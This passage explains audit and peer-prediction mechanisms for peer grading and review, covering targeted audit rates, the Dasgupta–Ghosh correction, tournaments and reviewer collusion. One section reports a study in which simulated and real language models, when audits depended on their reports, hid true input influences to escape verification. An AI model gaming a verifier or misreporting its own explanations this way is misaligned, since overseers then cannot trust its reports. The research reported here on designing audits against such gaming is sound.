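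Thirty shared items are easy to arrange when each takes seconds to review, but not when each is an essay. Even with 30, the estimate of Ben's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.13, compared with about 0.05 if the organiser had checked him against known answers. With five shared essays, the standard error would be about 0.33, and he could easily earn nothing for good work. The method also assumes that Ann's and Ben's errors are independent, so a bias they share would look like accuracy.

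### Choosing a scheme

The table compares the schemes for a class of 780 students. The first three rows assume five reviews each.

| Scheme | References needed | Burden on reviewers | Strength of the incentive | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of a fifth of essays | 156 | None extra | Dominant, if unaudited reports earn a fixed amount | Equal risk, but a third of students escape any check |
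| Pegs | 156 | None extra | Same as random audits | The instructor checks everyone once |
| Tree | 5 | None extra | The only equilibrium, if students know their level | Most students answer to other students |
| Hidden probes (TRUPEQA) | A handful | Half of all reviews go to probes | Precision pays whatever others do, if it takes no effort | Everyone answers to the staff |
| Chain from known items | About 30 | Dozens of shared items each | Dominant for reviewers who treat all items alike | Expected pay depends only on one's own accuracy |

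For essays in a class of a few hundred, pegs seem the best choice because they need no statistical model, students can understand them, and they duplicate no reviews. In a much larger course, the organiser has to choose between hidden probes and the tree. Hidden probes use up reviewing time but keep every student accountable to the staff. The tree saves that time but depends on students trusting several levels of strangers to be careful.

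The organiser can shorten the tree by marking more work. An instructor who grades 25 essays instead of five can put 25 students on the first level, 125 on the second and 625 on the third. This covers 775 students with one level fewer, and the instructor directly checks five times as many people.

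## Deciding which reports to audit

Most of the schemes so far fix the chance of an audit before any reports come in. An organiser can instead read the reports and then decide which ones to check. *Mechanical TA 2* chooses assignments at random by default, but instructors can make it favour those with high grades. Teaching assistants can also run extra checks based on who the reviewer is or whether an assignment's reviewers disagree.

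An audit is report-sensitive if its probability depends on what people report. Such audits can more than halve the audit workload, the expected share of items for which the organiser has to obtain a reference. But they also let reviewers influence their own chance of being audited, and a badly targeted scheme can reward guessing more than careful work.

### A separate rate for each grade

Zarkoob and colleagues worked out the largest possible saving in their two-grade model for reviewers who get a reward R only when an audit finds a match. In the standard example, 80 percent of items are good, everyone is right 90 percent of the time, and R is 25 times the effort cost c. A fixed audit rate then has to be 0.5.

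That rate is just high enough to deter reviewers from writing "good" on everything, because they expect to earn 1c less than a careful reviewer, which exactly cancels the effort saved. It is far higher than needed to deter them from writing "poor" on everything, which lowers their expected earnings by 7c when 1c would be enough.

Suppose the organiser audits "good" reports at rate x_a and "poor" reports at rate x_b. Reading beats always writing "good" if

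P_bb·x_b − P_ab·x_a ≥ c/R

and beats always writing "poor" if

P_aa·x_a − P_ab·x_b ≥ c/R

The first condition is the one used to set the fixed rate, except that each grade now has its own rate. The second is the same condition in reverse.

Raising either rate forces the other one up, so both are at their lowest when the two conditions hold exactly. If P_a and P_b are the chances that a careful evaluation comes out good or poor, the solution is

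x_a = (c/R)·P_b/D and x_b = (c/R)·P_a/D, where D = P_aa·P_bb − P_ab²

In the example, P_a is 0.74, P_b is 0.26 and D is 0.1024. The organiser should audit 10 percent of "good" reports and 29 percent of "poor" ones.

Zarkoob and colleagues proved that if careful reviewing has to be a dominant strategy, the organiser can't reduce the workload by looking at all the reports on an item as well, for example by auditing a lone "poor" more often than a unanimous one. A dominant strategy must be the best choice even when none of the other reviewers has opened the essay. Their reports then contain no information about it, so the organiser faces the same two conditions whatever they wrote, and needs the same two rates.

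To keep the workload down, the organiser can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each item. If the number is below 0.10, the organiser gets a reference and compares every report with it. If it is between 0.10 and 0.29, the organiser gets a reference only if at least one reviewer wrote "poor", and compares only the "poor" reports with it. With three reviewers, all of them write "good" on 58 percent of items, so the expected share of items that need a reference is 0.58 × 0.10 + 0.42 × 0.29, or 18 percent. With ten reviewers, at least one writes "poor" on 72 percent of items, and the share rises to 24 percent.

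When the number falls in the middle range, the organiser may have a reference and still not use it to audit the reviewers who wrote "good", even though doing so would take no extra work. Under this payment rule an audit is a chance to win R, so auditing more "good" reports makes it more profitable to write "good" without reading, and the organiser then has to audit more "poor" reports to compensate. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that, unless the two grades are equally common, any rule that uses each reference on all the reviewers needs more references overall. With three reviewers, the solution in their proof gives such rules a workload of at least 0.21.

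These rates give every reviewer the same chances as the lottery version of the payments weighted by rarity. In that version, the organiser audited 29 percent of all reports, and a match on "good" won R only 35 percent of the time, and 0.29 × 0.35 is 0.10. The only difference in the report-sensitive audit is that the organiser holds the lottery before getting the reference, and skips the references for reports that lose. So about two thirds of the fall from 0.5 to 0.18 comes from rewarding the rarer grade more generously, which an organiser can do without targeting audits.

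With separate rates for the two grades, the reward R has to be at least 7.2c, compared with 12.5c for simple matching at a fixed rate. Separate rates still work when 95 percent of items are good, provided that R is at least 28c. If the two grades are equally common, the two rates are the same and the organiser saves nothing.

### When an audit can only hurt

Instructors who target audits usually check the high marks instead, because they expect lazy or generous reviewers to give them. Whether they are right depends on the payment rule. The following calculation, which is original to this text, repeats the derivation for the rule "paid unless an audit finds a mismatch".

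Under this rule, a reviewer wants to avoid audits. A reviewer who writes "good" on everything loses R when an audit finds a poor reference, so the organiser deters her by auditing "good" reports more often. The two conditions are the same as before, except that x_a and x_b are swapped. The organiser should now audit 29 percent of "good" reports and 10 percent of "poor" ones.

| Scheme, with R = 25c | Rate for "good" | Rate for "poor" | Workload, 1 reviewer | Workload, 3 reviewers | Workload, 10 reviewers |
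|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, simple matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed rate, weighted by rarity | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Separate rates, paid only when audited and matching | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Separate rates, paid unless an audit finds a mismatch | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The saving is smaller because most reports are "good", and good reports now need frequent audits. But careful reviewers benefit, because they lose R on about 35 reports in 1,000, compared with 90 at the fixed rate.

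Using audit rates designed for one rule with the other rule is worse than not targeting audits. Suppose an audit can lower a reviewer's pay but never raise it, and the organiser audits 10 percent of "good" reports and 29 percent of "poor" ones. A careful reviewer then loses R 3.5 percent of the time, while someone who always writes "good" loses it 2.6 percent of the time. Reviewers would therefore earn more on average by writing "good" without reading the essay, even if reading it took no effort.

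### What the saving costs

Zarkoob and colleagues assume that reviewers care only about their pay and their effort. The separate rates have a serious weakness if some reviewers also have rivals. At the fixed rate of 0.5, a reviewer was much better off working carefully than always writing "poor", which protected authors from spite. The separate rates save work by removing that difference. Careful reviewing, always writing "good" and always writing "poor" all leave a reviewer equally well off, so even the slightest grudge is enough to make her prefer writing "poor".

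The organiser can restore some of the protection by auditing more. If a reviewer might gain 2c by marking down a good essay, the right-hand side of the second condition rises from 0.04 to about 0.10. Under "paid only when audited and matching", the audit rates become 0.20 for "good" and 0.34 for "poor", and the workload with three reviewers rises from 0.18 to 0.26. That is still about half the workload of the fixed rate, so separate rates seem worth using even where rivalry is a problem, as long as the organiser allows for rivalry when setting them.

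### Auditing disagreements

In Rai's scheme for poverty aid, the agency surveys only neighbours who contradict each other. Olckers and Walsh point out that two honest people can disagree by chance.

In the two-grade example, two careful reviewers disagree on 18 percent of items, so the organiser has to pay for some audits even when nobody is lying or guessing. The reviewers' errors don't weaken the incentive to read, however. Suppose a reviewer is paid unless an audit finds a mismatch, and her colleague reads carefully. If the organiser audits only disagreements, and audits all of them, reading lowers her chance of losing R by 0.08. This is the same reduction as if the organiser audited everything, because the skipped audits would have penalised readers and guessers equally often.

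When R is 25c, auditing half of the disagreements is enough, for a workload of 0.09. With two reviewers and the same payment rule, using a separate audit rate for each grade would require a workload of 0.26.

The problem is the same as with Rai's neighbours. If her colleague writes "good" on everything, she can do the same and never face an audit. Suppose audit rates depend only on whether the two reports agree. To make her better off reading both when the colleague always writes "good" and when he always writes "poor", the organiser has to audit agreements and disagreements equally often, at the old rate of 0.5. Targeting disagreements is therefore a good choice only if the organiser is confident that most reviewers will read.

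In *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information*, Rai also requires that audits can verify what people say and that the government commits to a fixed budget for each community. Under a fixed budget, whatever a household gains by lying comes out of its neighbours' share, so the community as a whole gains nothing. Otherwise, two rich households could both gain at the government's expense by vouching for each other's poverty. Limiting the number of top grades in a course similarly discourages students from inflating each other's marks, but it also gives them a reason to mark each other down.

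### Nominations, suspicious patterns and comparisons

An organiser can also ask the participants whom to audit. Olckers and Walsh describe a model of criminal networks by Bao and colleagues, in which the authorities pick one person at random and ask them to nominate an associate. The authorities audit both but fine only the one found to be more involved in crime, so the first person's best chance of avoiding the fine is to name the worst offender they know.

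Random errors in the audits weaken this incentive but don't reverse it. Suppose someone's true level of criminal activity is 5, they know one associate at 6 and another at 8, and each audit has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. They have a 36 percent chance of paying the fine if they nominate the associate at 6, compared with 14 percent if they nominate the one at 8.

The scheme would work poorly in peer grading, where students rarely know how carefully their classmates mark. It also always fines one of the two people, so if everyone reviews honestly, every fine is a false penalty.

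An organiser can use statistical tests to look for reviewers whose reports are suspiciously good for themselves. Olckers and Walsh cite work by Stelmakh and colleagues on testing whether a reviewer's rankings improved their own position through manipulation or by chance. Errors make this hard when each person submits only a few reports. Suppose each student compares five pairs of classmates, and an honest comparison is as likely to help the student's own position as to hurt it. All five will help by luck one time in 32, so a test that flags this pattern will flag about 31 students in an honest class of 1,000. It will also usually miss a student who lies about one rival and tells the truth about everyone else. The test is therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to audit, but a bad basis for penalties.

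A competitive audit compares participants' reports and concentrates on the most suspicious ones. In *Compliance and Truthfulness*, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (2023) compared competitive audits with random ones in an online experiment on harmful emissions, both when participants had information about each other's emissions and when they didn't. Competitive audits used this information and brought emissions closer to the socially best level, while random audits did not. Participants still fell somewhat short of full compliance with the target. They were reporting on emissions they chose themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about how people would judge one another's work.

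Comparing reviewers with each other works well when an error affects all of them. If an assignment is unusually hard to mark, they will all be further from the reference, and nobody will stand out. The method handles individual errors less well, because someone always has the most suspicious report. When everyone is honest, that person has probably made a large mistake or noticed something the others missed.

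### Making every lie equally unattractive

Economists and computer scientists have a more developed theory of audits for people who report on themselves, such as applicants for benefits. This theory does not account for the effort of reading, but it applies to dishonest reviewers because it is about which false reports are worth making.

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that helps everyone whose score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on what applicants say about themselves. The agency can carry out a fixed number of audits, and anyone caught lying loses the help and pays a fine. The best policy is to skip applicants who would have passed whatever they said, and audit all other successful applicants at the same rate. Every lie that gets someone over the threshold brings the same benefit,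 so if some lies were less likely to be audited, liars would choose those.

Suppose 300 applications pass, the agency can audit 40, the help is worth 10 and the fine is 50. If audits are error-free and take place before the help is given, misreporting brings no expected gain when the audit rate is at least 10/(10 + 50), or 0.167. Spreading the audits over all 300 applications gives a rate of 0.133, which is too low. If 100 of the applicants would have passed anyway, the agency can spread its audits over the other 200, which gives a high enough rate of 0.2.

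In peer evaluation, the organiser can skip auditing reports that the reviewer could not gain from, such as praise for a rival. But this requires knowing who the rivals are, and it would not catch a reviewer who praises everyone without reading their work.

When the agency has a limited number of prizes for the highest scores, as in most peer evaluation, the uniform rate is only approximately best. A bigger lie may then be worth more than a smaller one, and how much more depends on the other applicants. Estornell and colleagues show that the uniform rate is still best if honesty has to be a dominant strategy.

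Claims that pay more when false should be audited more often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* describes a method that raises the audit rate on the most valuable claim until lying about it is no more attractive than lying about the next one, then raises the rates on both, and so on down. If a claim pays v and the penalty for lying is F, an audit rate of (v − u)/F makes a false claim worth u on average. For example, if the possible payments are 100, 80 and 50 and the penalty is 200, audit rates of 0.25, 0.15 and 0 make every false claim worth 50 on average, so someone entitled to 50 has no reason to lie.

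If the audit budget is below a certain threshold, everyone might claim the highest amount. The paper calculates this threshold as the number of claimants times the difference between the two highest payments, divided by the penalty for a false top claim. With 1,000 claimants and the same payments, it is 1,000 × 20/200, or 100 audits. If everyone claims a payment of 100, then 100 audits cover a tenth of the claims, and the expected penalty for a false claim is 20. Before any penalty, someone entitled to 80 also gains 20 by claiming 100, and anyone entitled to less gains more.

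If only the 50 people who deserved the top payment had claimed it, the agency could have checked them all with the same 100 audits. When many people lie, each liar is less likely to be audited. Above the threshold, the agency can choose a policy that rules out this outcome, although some people may still lie. An instructor has the same problem when a whole class gives top marks and the instructor has time to check only a few of them.

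### A cutoff below which nobody checks

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call some of them in to check. Their rule sets a cutoff. Anyone who claims less gets the cutoff grade without a check. Above it, the teacher checks a claim of t with probability

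(t − cutoff)/(t + fine)

and a student who fails the check gets a grade of minus the fine. With a cutoff of 50, a maximum score of 100 and no fine, the teacher checks 17 percent of students who claim 60, 37.5 percent of those who claim 80 and half of those who claim 100. A liar expects a grade of 50 whatever she claims, and an honest student gets at least that.

The drawback is that weak students get better grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues proved that, with error-free checks, no other rule can reduce both this inflation and the number of checks while making honesty a dominant strategy and never taking marks from honest students. If scores are distributed as they are on the SAT, an American admissions test, checking 20 percent of students keeps the average inflation below 5 percent of the grade.

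The rule fails if checks are noisy, because an honest student who does badly on the day of the check looks like a liar. Meir and colleagues propose replacement rules that need many more checks. In the simplest, scores run from 0 to 1, and the teacher checks each student with a probability equal to the score she claims. An unchecked student gets her claimed score plus 0.25. A checked student gets 0.75 less than twice her score on the check, which can be negative.

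If scores are evenly spread, this rule checks half of all students and inflates grades by 0.083 on average. By Meir and colleagues' formulas, the cutoff rule with error-free checks and the same maximum penalty would produce the same inflation while checking only 11 percent. They suspect that, under limited liability, no rule does better when checks are noisy than randomly choosing between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

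### Reports that avoid scrutiny

The cutoff is safe because a student who claims a low score gains nothing beyond what every student gets. In peer evaluation, however, reviewers can have a reason to misreport in either direction. A spiteful reviewer can mark down a rival without risk if the instructor audits only high marks, and a reviewer can just as safely inflate a friend's mark if the instructor audits only low ones.

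In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how strong the incentive to avoid scrutiny can be. They study large language models that answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier can test a part's rating by changing the part several times and seeing how often the answer changes, but it lacks the resources to test every part. The obvious policy is to test mainly the parts the model rated as important.

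Under that policy, an agent can avoid the test by rating a part at zero, while an honest rating above zero loses some points on average because a few trials give only a rough estimate of the true influence. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a simulated agent that maximised its score. It rated 36.9 percent of the parts at zero even though they had influenced the answer. When given a bonus for each part it reported as important, the agent instead exaggerated the influence of parts that had none. When audits were chosen without regard to the reports, all of its ratings were honest. Reserving 10 percent of the budget for audits of this kind was enough to make about 98 percent of the ratings honest.

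Zhang and colleagues also tested five real language models, giving each a list of possible reports with their expected scores. The models overwhelmingly chose to hide influences when the reports determined what was audited, and to report honestly when they didn't. Without the scores, the models adapted much less. The researchers compared only those two policies on real models, so the evidence for the 10 percent reserve comes from the simulated agent.

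The share of its budget that the verifier must reserve also depends on how noisy the audits are. Suppose a change to any part of the input changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three changes to each part it tests. An honest rating then loses 0.083 points per audit on average, and a rating of zero loses 0.333. By the paper's formula, rating honestly is better than rating everything at zero only if the verifier reserves more than 25 percent of its budget. A smaller reserve is enough when changes to most parts either always change the answer or never do.

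For peer evaluation, it is safer to calculate the reserve (the part of the audit workload that doesn't depend on the reports) from the deterrence conditions. In the two-grade example under "paid unless an audit finds a mismatch", the organiser has to audit at least 10 percent of the reports with the less suspicious grade. The total workload with three reviewers is 0.26, so the reserve is 39 percent of it. If the organiser cut the reserve to a tenth of the budget, reviewers could do better by writing "poor" on everything than by reading.

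Auditing reports at random, regardless of their content, also gives the organiser an unbiased estimate of how common each grade is and how often honest reviewers contradict the reference. The organiser needs both figures to set the rates for targeted audits. Targeted audits can't provide them, because checking only suspicious reports would make reviewers seem wrong more often than they are.

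## Whether to score unaudited reports against other reviewers

Even well-targeted audits leave most reports unchecked, so the organiser has to decide how to score the rest. The simplest option is to give every unaudited report the same score. The alternative is peer prediction, in which an unaudited report's score depends on what other reviewers wrote. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. The argument for it is that other reviews seem informative. If five students have graded an essay, for example, four of the grades seem useful for judging the fifth. But one prominent result is that peer prediction increases the number of audits an organiser needs.

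### Rewarding agreement

The simplest form of peer prediction is output agreement, which pays a reviewer whenever her report matches a randomly chosen colleague's report on the same item. Its flaw is that everyone can write "good" on everything and always get paid.

Dasgupta and Ghosh devised a correction for chance agreement that deals with this flaw. Suppose Ann and Ben grade the same four essays. The first two are good and the last two poor, and the first and third happen to be long. The organiser works out how often their reports on the same essay match, then subtracts how often Ann's report on one essay matches Ben's report on a different one.

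| What Ann and Ben do | Matches on the same essay | Matches on different essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and make no mistakes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Both read, but Ben marks essay 2 "poor" | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Both always write "good" | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| Both write "good" if the essay is long | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Ann reads and Ben goes by length | 2 of 4 | 6 of 12 | 0 |

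Always writing "good" is still an equilibrium, but it brings no reward, and a reviewer can't gain anything by reading while everyone else writes "good". Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest reviewing is also an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium rewards anyone more, as long as reviewers treat all their items alike.

Their proof assumes that a reviewer who doesn't read can only toss a coin. In practice, Ann and Ben can both go by length. If they do, they score as much as they would by reading flawlessly, and twice as much as by reading with one mistake. Going by length is also an equilibrium, because if Ben does it, Ann's score falls from 0.67 to 0 when she starts reading.

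The same assumption also limits Dasgupta and Ghosh's result that a few trusted reviewers are enough to eliminate the equilibria in which nobody reads. If the other reviewers toss coins, a reviewer earns nothing by tossing one too, so a large enough reward makes reading worthwhile however small the chance of being compared with a trusted reviewer. But if they all go by length, a reviewer who reads instead gives up a reliable reward from matching her colleagues for a small chance of being compared with someone who has read the essay.

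### The case for a constant payment

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no rule can solve this problem in general if it uses only the reviewers' reports and doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how those reports are distributed.

Suppose that under any rule that scores unaudited reports against other reviewers, reports based on quality earn more in one course than reports based on length. In a second course, the patterns are swapped, so that opinions about quality vary as length did in the first course, and length varies as those opinions did. The organiser can't tell the two courses apart and pays the same amounts for the same reports, so reports based on length earn more in the second course. If both kinds of report earn the same, all reviewers are still better off going by length, because it saves them the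 effort of reading.

This proves that each rule fails in at least one course, but not necessarily in all of them. The bad case is realistic, though, because two people will nearly always agree about which essay is longer, while two careful committees at NeurIPS disagreed about whether to accept almost a quarter of the papers.

The organiser could try to fix the problem with audits. In a hybrid scheme, audited reports earn a payment based on the reference and the rest earn a peer-prediction score. Let x be the audit rate and c the effort cost of reading. Let A be how much more an audited reviewer expects to earn by reading than by going by length. With a constant payment for unaudited reports, reading is the better choice if

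xA ≥ c

In the hybrid, unaudited reports matter too. If L is how much more they earn when reviewers go by length, the condition becomes

xA − (1 − x)L ≥ c

So whenever L is zero or more, the hybrid needs at least as many audits as the constant payment.

The meaning of L depends on how the organiser tries to make honest reviewing the best equilibrium. One way is to make everyone better off when they all read than when they all go by length. L is then the difference between what two reviewers who go by length earn from each other and what two who read earn. The other way is to make it worthwhile for a single reviewer to stop going by length even when everyone else does, so that going by length is no longer an equilibrium. L is then what she loses by no longer matching her colleagues.

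The theorem, which is Theorem 3 in the paper, has one condition. If reading took no effort and there were no audits, reporting the cue would have to be an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honest reviewing. Gao and colleagues checked this for every rule of this kind they knew of, and all of them met it. The list includes

- output agreement,
- the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rarer grade,
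- the Dasgupta–Ghosh correction and its extension to more than two grades, and
- several "truth serums" that also ask reviewers to predict each other's reports, if the formula that scores the predictions treats all grades alike.

They assume a cue that every reviewer sees the same way and that divides the items evenly among the grades. The cue need not be related to quality. For example, reviewers could write "good" whenever an item's title starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet.

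A calculation original to this text shows how large the difference can be. It uses the standard example with a maximum payment of 25c, and assumes that half the essays are long and that length is unrelated to quality. If the organiser scores audited reports by matching corrected for chance and pays a constant for unaudited ones, the audit rate has to be 0.39, as before. If the organiser instead uses the same correction to score unaudited reports against a colleague's, A is 2.56c and L is 3.69c, and the audit rate has to be 0.75 before everyone is better off reading. Breaking up the length equilibrium would take a rate of 0.82.

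The guarantee is also weaker, despite the extra audits. Careful reviewing is no longer a dominant strategy, and at a rate of 0.75 it is only the better of two equilibria.

### Which equilibrium would people choose?

But if Ann's colleagues all read their essays, reading raises her expected pay by 2.56c whether or not her report is audited. That more than covers her effort, so the organiser needs no audits. The case against peer prediction therefore depends on how likely reviewers are to settle on something other than reading.

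The evidence is limited, but some of it is discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, in which people recruited online played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They quickly began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. A control group that received a flat payment reported more truthfully.

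Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit. Players saw exactly what each combination of reports would pay and had many rounds to learn. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat payment. In a trial in a real class, by contrast, the peer truth serum improved grading by a small but statistically significant amount. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concluded that the evidence that they work was sparse and generally weak, and advised against using them where verification is possible.

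Strangers who review once and can't talk to each other may not find a shared shortcut unless it is obvious. Students who grade each other every week and see their scores have much more opportunity to learn one, such as giving long essays high grades.

### Counting money instead of audits

Xu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about peer prediction by considering total payments instead of the number of audits a scheme needs. They calculate how much an organiser has to pay to get a given level of effort when no payment can be negative.

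They also change how scores turn into money. The organiser runs a tournament, ranking reviewers by score and paying a fixed amount for each rank. In their simplest example, two reviewers compete for one prize. Effort of e costs a reviewer e², and her score is her effort plus random noise. The noise has a variance of 1 from luck in her own work, plus σ² from the organiser's imperfect way of measuring it. For both to choose effort ξ, the prize has to be

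4ξ√(π(1 + σ²))

This comes from setting the extra chance of winning from slightly more effort, multiplied by the prize, equal to the extra cost of that effort. With perfect measurement, the prize has to be about 7.1ξ. If σ² is 3, it doubles to 14.2ξ, because a little more effort does less to decide who wins a noisy contest. (The prize must also cover the two reviewers' combined effort, or they won't take part.)

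Auditing more items makes the scores less noisy and so saves prize money. Peer prediction can do the same, since every report provides some evidence even if no single reviewer is reliable. Xu and colleagues can therefore measure any scoring rule by its spot check equivalence, the share of items the organiser would have to audit with perfect references to do equally well. A rule with an equivalence of 0.5 does as well as auditing half the items this way.

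Xu and colleagues' main simulation has 50 agents and 500 tasks, with five agents per task, so each agent submits 50 reports. There are four possible grades. At full effort, agents are right between 67 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the true grade, and at zero effort they choose a grade at random. Xu and colleagues took the full-effort figures from a set of judgements by online workers. Each agent earns a fixed amount for every other agent they outscore.

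At an effort level of 0.6, output agreement and the peer truth serum both did better than auditing 60 percent of the tasks. The extended Dasgupta–Ghosh correction and two similar rules did slightly worse than auditing half. These three rules improved when agents had more tasks, because they rely on estimates of how two people's reports are related. Output agreement and the peer truth serum, which are simpler, performed about the same with any number of tasks.

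All the peer-prediction rules did poorly when reviewers made little effort. A colleague's report is then mostly noise, and so is any score based on it. Peer prediction therefore works best in groups that already work hard, and is a poor way to improve a group that doesn't.

The simulation leaves out most of what worried Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown. Its agents truthfully report whatever they see, and those who make no effort guess independently rather than from a shared cue. The calculation also assumes everyone has already chosen the same effort, then finds the payment that makes small changes unprofitable. Xu and colleagues call this a local equilibrium. It doesn't rule out a large change, such as everyone giving up together.

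The assumption of truthful reporting matters greatly for the rules that won. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested similar rules on simulated and real peer grading. They found that the rules whose scores best tracked the quality of a student's reports were also highly susceptible to strategic reporting. Most rules from the literature tracked quality poorly compared with simple baselines. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some rules better at tracking quality and less susceptible to strategic reporting.

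Burrell and Schoenebeck also object to judging these schemes by averages alone. An 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not the same as a B, even if the average is about a B. Students typically grade only three to six submissions per assignment, so luck can greatly affect their score.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two analyses contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest.

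| | Gao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Audits | Money |
| Payment | Fixed in advance for each audited report | By rank, scaled to produce the desired effort |
| Effort | Read or don't read | Any level from none to full |
| Reports made without effort | Identical, because everyone sees the same cue | Independent guesses |
| Honesty | Reviewers may lie | Assumed |
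| Standard | Dominant strategy for the constant payment, best equilibrium for the hybrid | Local equilibrium |

Xu and colleagues argue that Theorem 3 assumes its conclusion, since a rule that pays at least as much for a shared cue as for honest work has a spot check equivalence of zero. That seems too harsh, because the condition holds whenever a cue that everyone can see exists, and they accept that such cues are common. Their example is people who rate a language model's answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. They call this potentially a very strong critique.

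They have a stronger case about money. In the standard example, suppose there are no audits and the organiser scores every report against a colleague's with the Dasgupta–Ghosh correction. If everyone else reads, a maximum payment of 9.8c is just enough to make reading worthwhile, and the organiser pays an average of 5.9c per report. Rewarding only audited reports would require the same payments, plus the cost of the audits. But if the reviewers all switch to going by length, the organiser pays 7.3c per report for information about length and has no audits to detect the switch.

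An organiser can get the savings from a tournament without peer prediction. Xu and colleagues' benchmark is a tournament in which reviewers compete on their audited reports and unaudited reports earn nothing extra.

### Newer attempts to fix peer prediction

The impossibility result applies to organisers who know nothing about the cue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) avoids it by assuming that the organiser can obtain samples of the cue. It deals with workers who paste in answers from a language model, so the organiser collects answers from a model and rewards workers only for agreement that those answers don't explain.

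The four essays show why this works. Suppose the organiser compares long essays only with long ones and short essays only with short ones. If Ann and Ben go by length, they agree on essay 1, but Ann's report on essay 1 also matches Ben's on essay 3, so their score falls from 0.67 to 0. If they read without mistakes, essays 1 and 3 get different grades and their score rises to 1. However, the organiser has to guess the right cue, because a correction for length won't catch reviewers who coordinate on formatting.

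A different problem arises even when every reviewer reads the essays. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers reviewers whose impressions are finer than the grades they can give. A reviewer who thinks an essay falls just short of "good" may still expect a colleague to call it good, and she then does better under output agreement by writing "good" too. If everyone reasons this way, the standard for "good" drops, and slightly worse essays become the new borderline cases. The paper works out which standards are stable under several scoring rules.

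Tournaments and bonuses create another incentive to misreport, because reviewers stop caring about their average score. For example, when two reviewers share only two items, the extended Dasgupta–Ghosh correction gives its lowest possible score only to someone who reports two different grades. A reviewer who only needs to avoid that score can write "good" twice. A lottery removes this incentive too, but the added luck can make scores much less sensitive to effort. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues calculate a tenfold reduction for output agreement with a single lottery over 100 reports.

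They also propose a rule for two grades, enforced agreement, that needs no lottery. The organiser decides in advance how many of each grade a reviewer's reports should contain, say eight "good" and two "poor". If she writes "good" ten times, the organiser changes two of them at random to "poor", then applies output agreement. She gains nothing by overusing the common grade, and honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any target score if her colleagues are honest too. In simulations with a bonus for scores above a threshold, this rule needed less money than any other they tested. But the guarantee assumes honest colleagues, so it doesn't cover a group that grades by length.

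Lyon and colleagues designed *PeerBTS* for competitions in which the only reward is being selected. An impartial rule fills most of the places, and a lottery fills the rest. A reviewer's chance in the lottery depends on how her reports compare with those of other reviewers and on how well she predicts what they will report. Honest reviewing is an equilibrium, but Lyon and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying incentive is to conform to the other reviewers.

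The reward is also weak. In their simulations, the best predictors gained only about 20 percent more from the lottery than poor ones, and the quality of the winners fell as the lottery filled more places. They recommend reserving very few places for the lottery and note that one is enough to create the incentive.

In a pilot at a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers, predictions of a paper's final average score were off by 0.69 on a five-point scale. Lyon and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers can predict well if they try. But the reviewers had written only a brief first assessment of each paper, so the result may equally show that predicting the consensus doesn't require careful reading. An organiser with access to references could award the lottery tickets for accuracy in audits instead.

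### A rule for choosing

The organiser should first calculate the audit rate needed with a constant payment for unaudited reports. If the organiser can carry out that many audits, the constant payment is the better choice, because it doesn't depend on what reviewers expect of each other and is easy to explain. If the organiser can carry out the audits but can't afford the payments, it can run a tournament that ranks reviewers by their audit scores.

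Peer prediction is worth considering when the organiser can't get enough references, and when reviewers have little chance to coordinate and will probably work fairly hard anyway. The organiser should then correct for the most obvious cues and tie only a small share of pay to agreement.

A few random audits are also worthwhile because they can show whether agreement between reviewers is still informative. In the standard example, two careful reviewers both contradict the reference on 9 percent of items, mostly because the reference is wrong. Two reviewers who judge by length both contradict it on 50 percent. In 30 audits, that is about 3 items compared with 15, a large enough difference for the organiser to tell when to go back to paying a constant.

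## Collusion, recognisable audits and audits that are never carried out

The audit rates in earlier sections are based on the assumptions that reviewers act alone, can't tell which reports the organiser will check, and believe the checks will happen. If any of these assumptions is wrong, an audit rate that is high enough in theory may deter nobody.

### Deals between reviewers

A side deal raises the gain from misreporting. Suppose a lie is worth 10 to a lone reviewer, the penalty is 50 and d − f is 0.7, so the organiser must audit 28.6 percent of reports. If a friend offers her a favour worth another 10 for the same lie, the required rate doubles to 57.1 percent. A deal can also give her a reason to praise a rival, and the organiser might have thought it safe not to audit such reports.

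Jecmen and colleagues quote an account of a computing conference where investigators found that committee members and authors had colluded to bid for and push each other's papers. Strangers now arrange this publicly on social media. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes posts in which reviewers offer to bid on each other's submissions and give them high scores.

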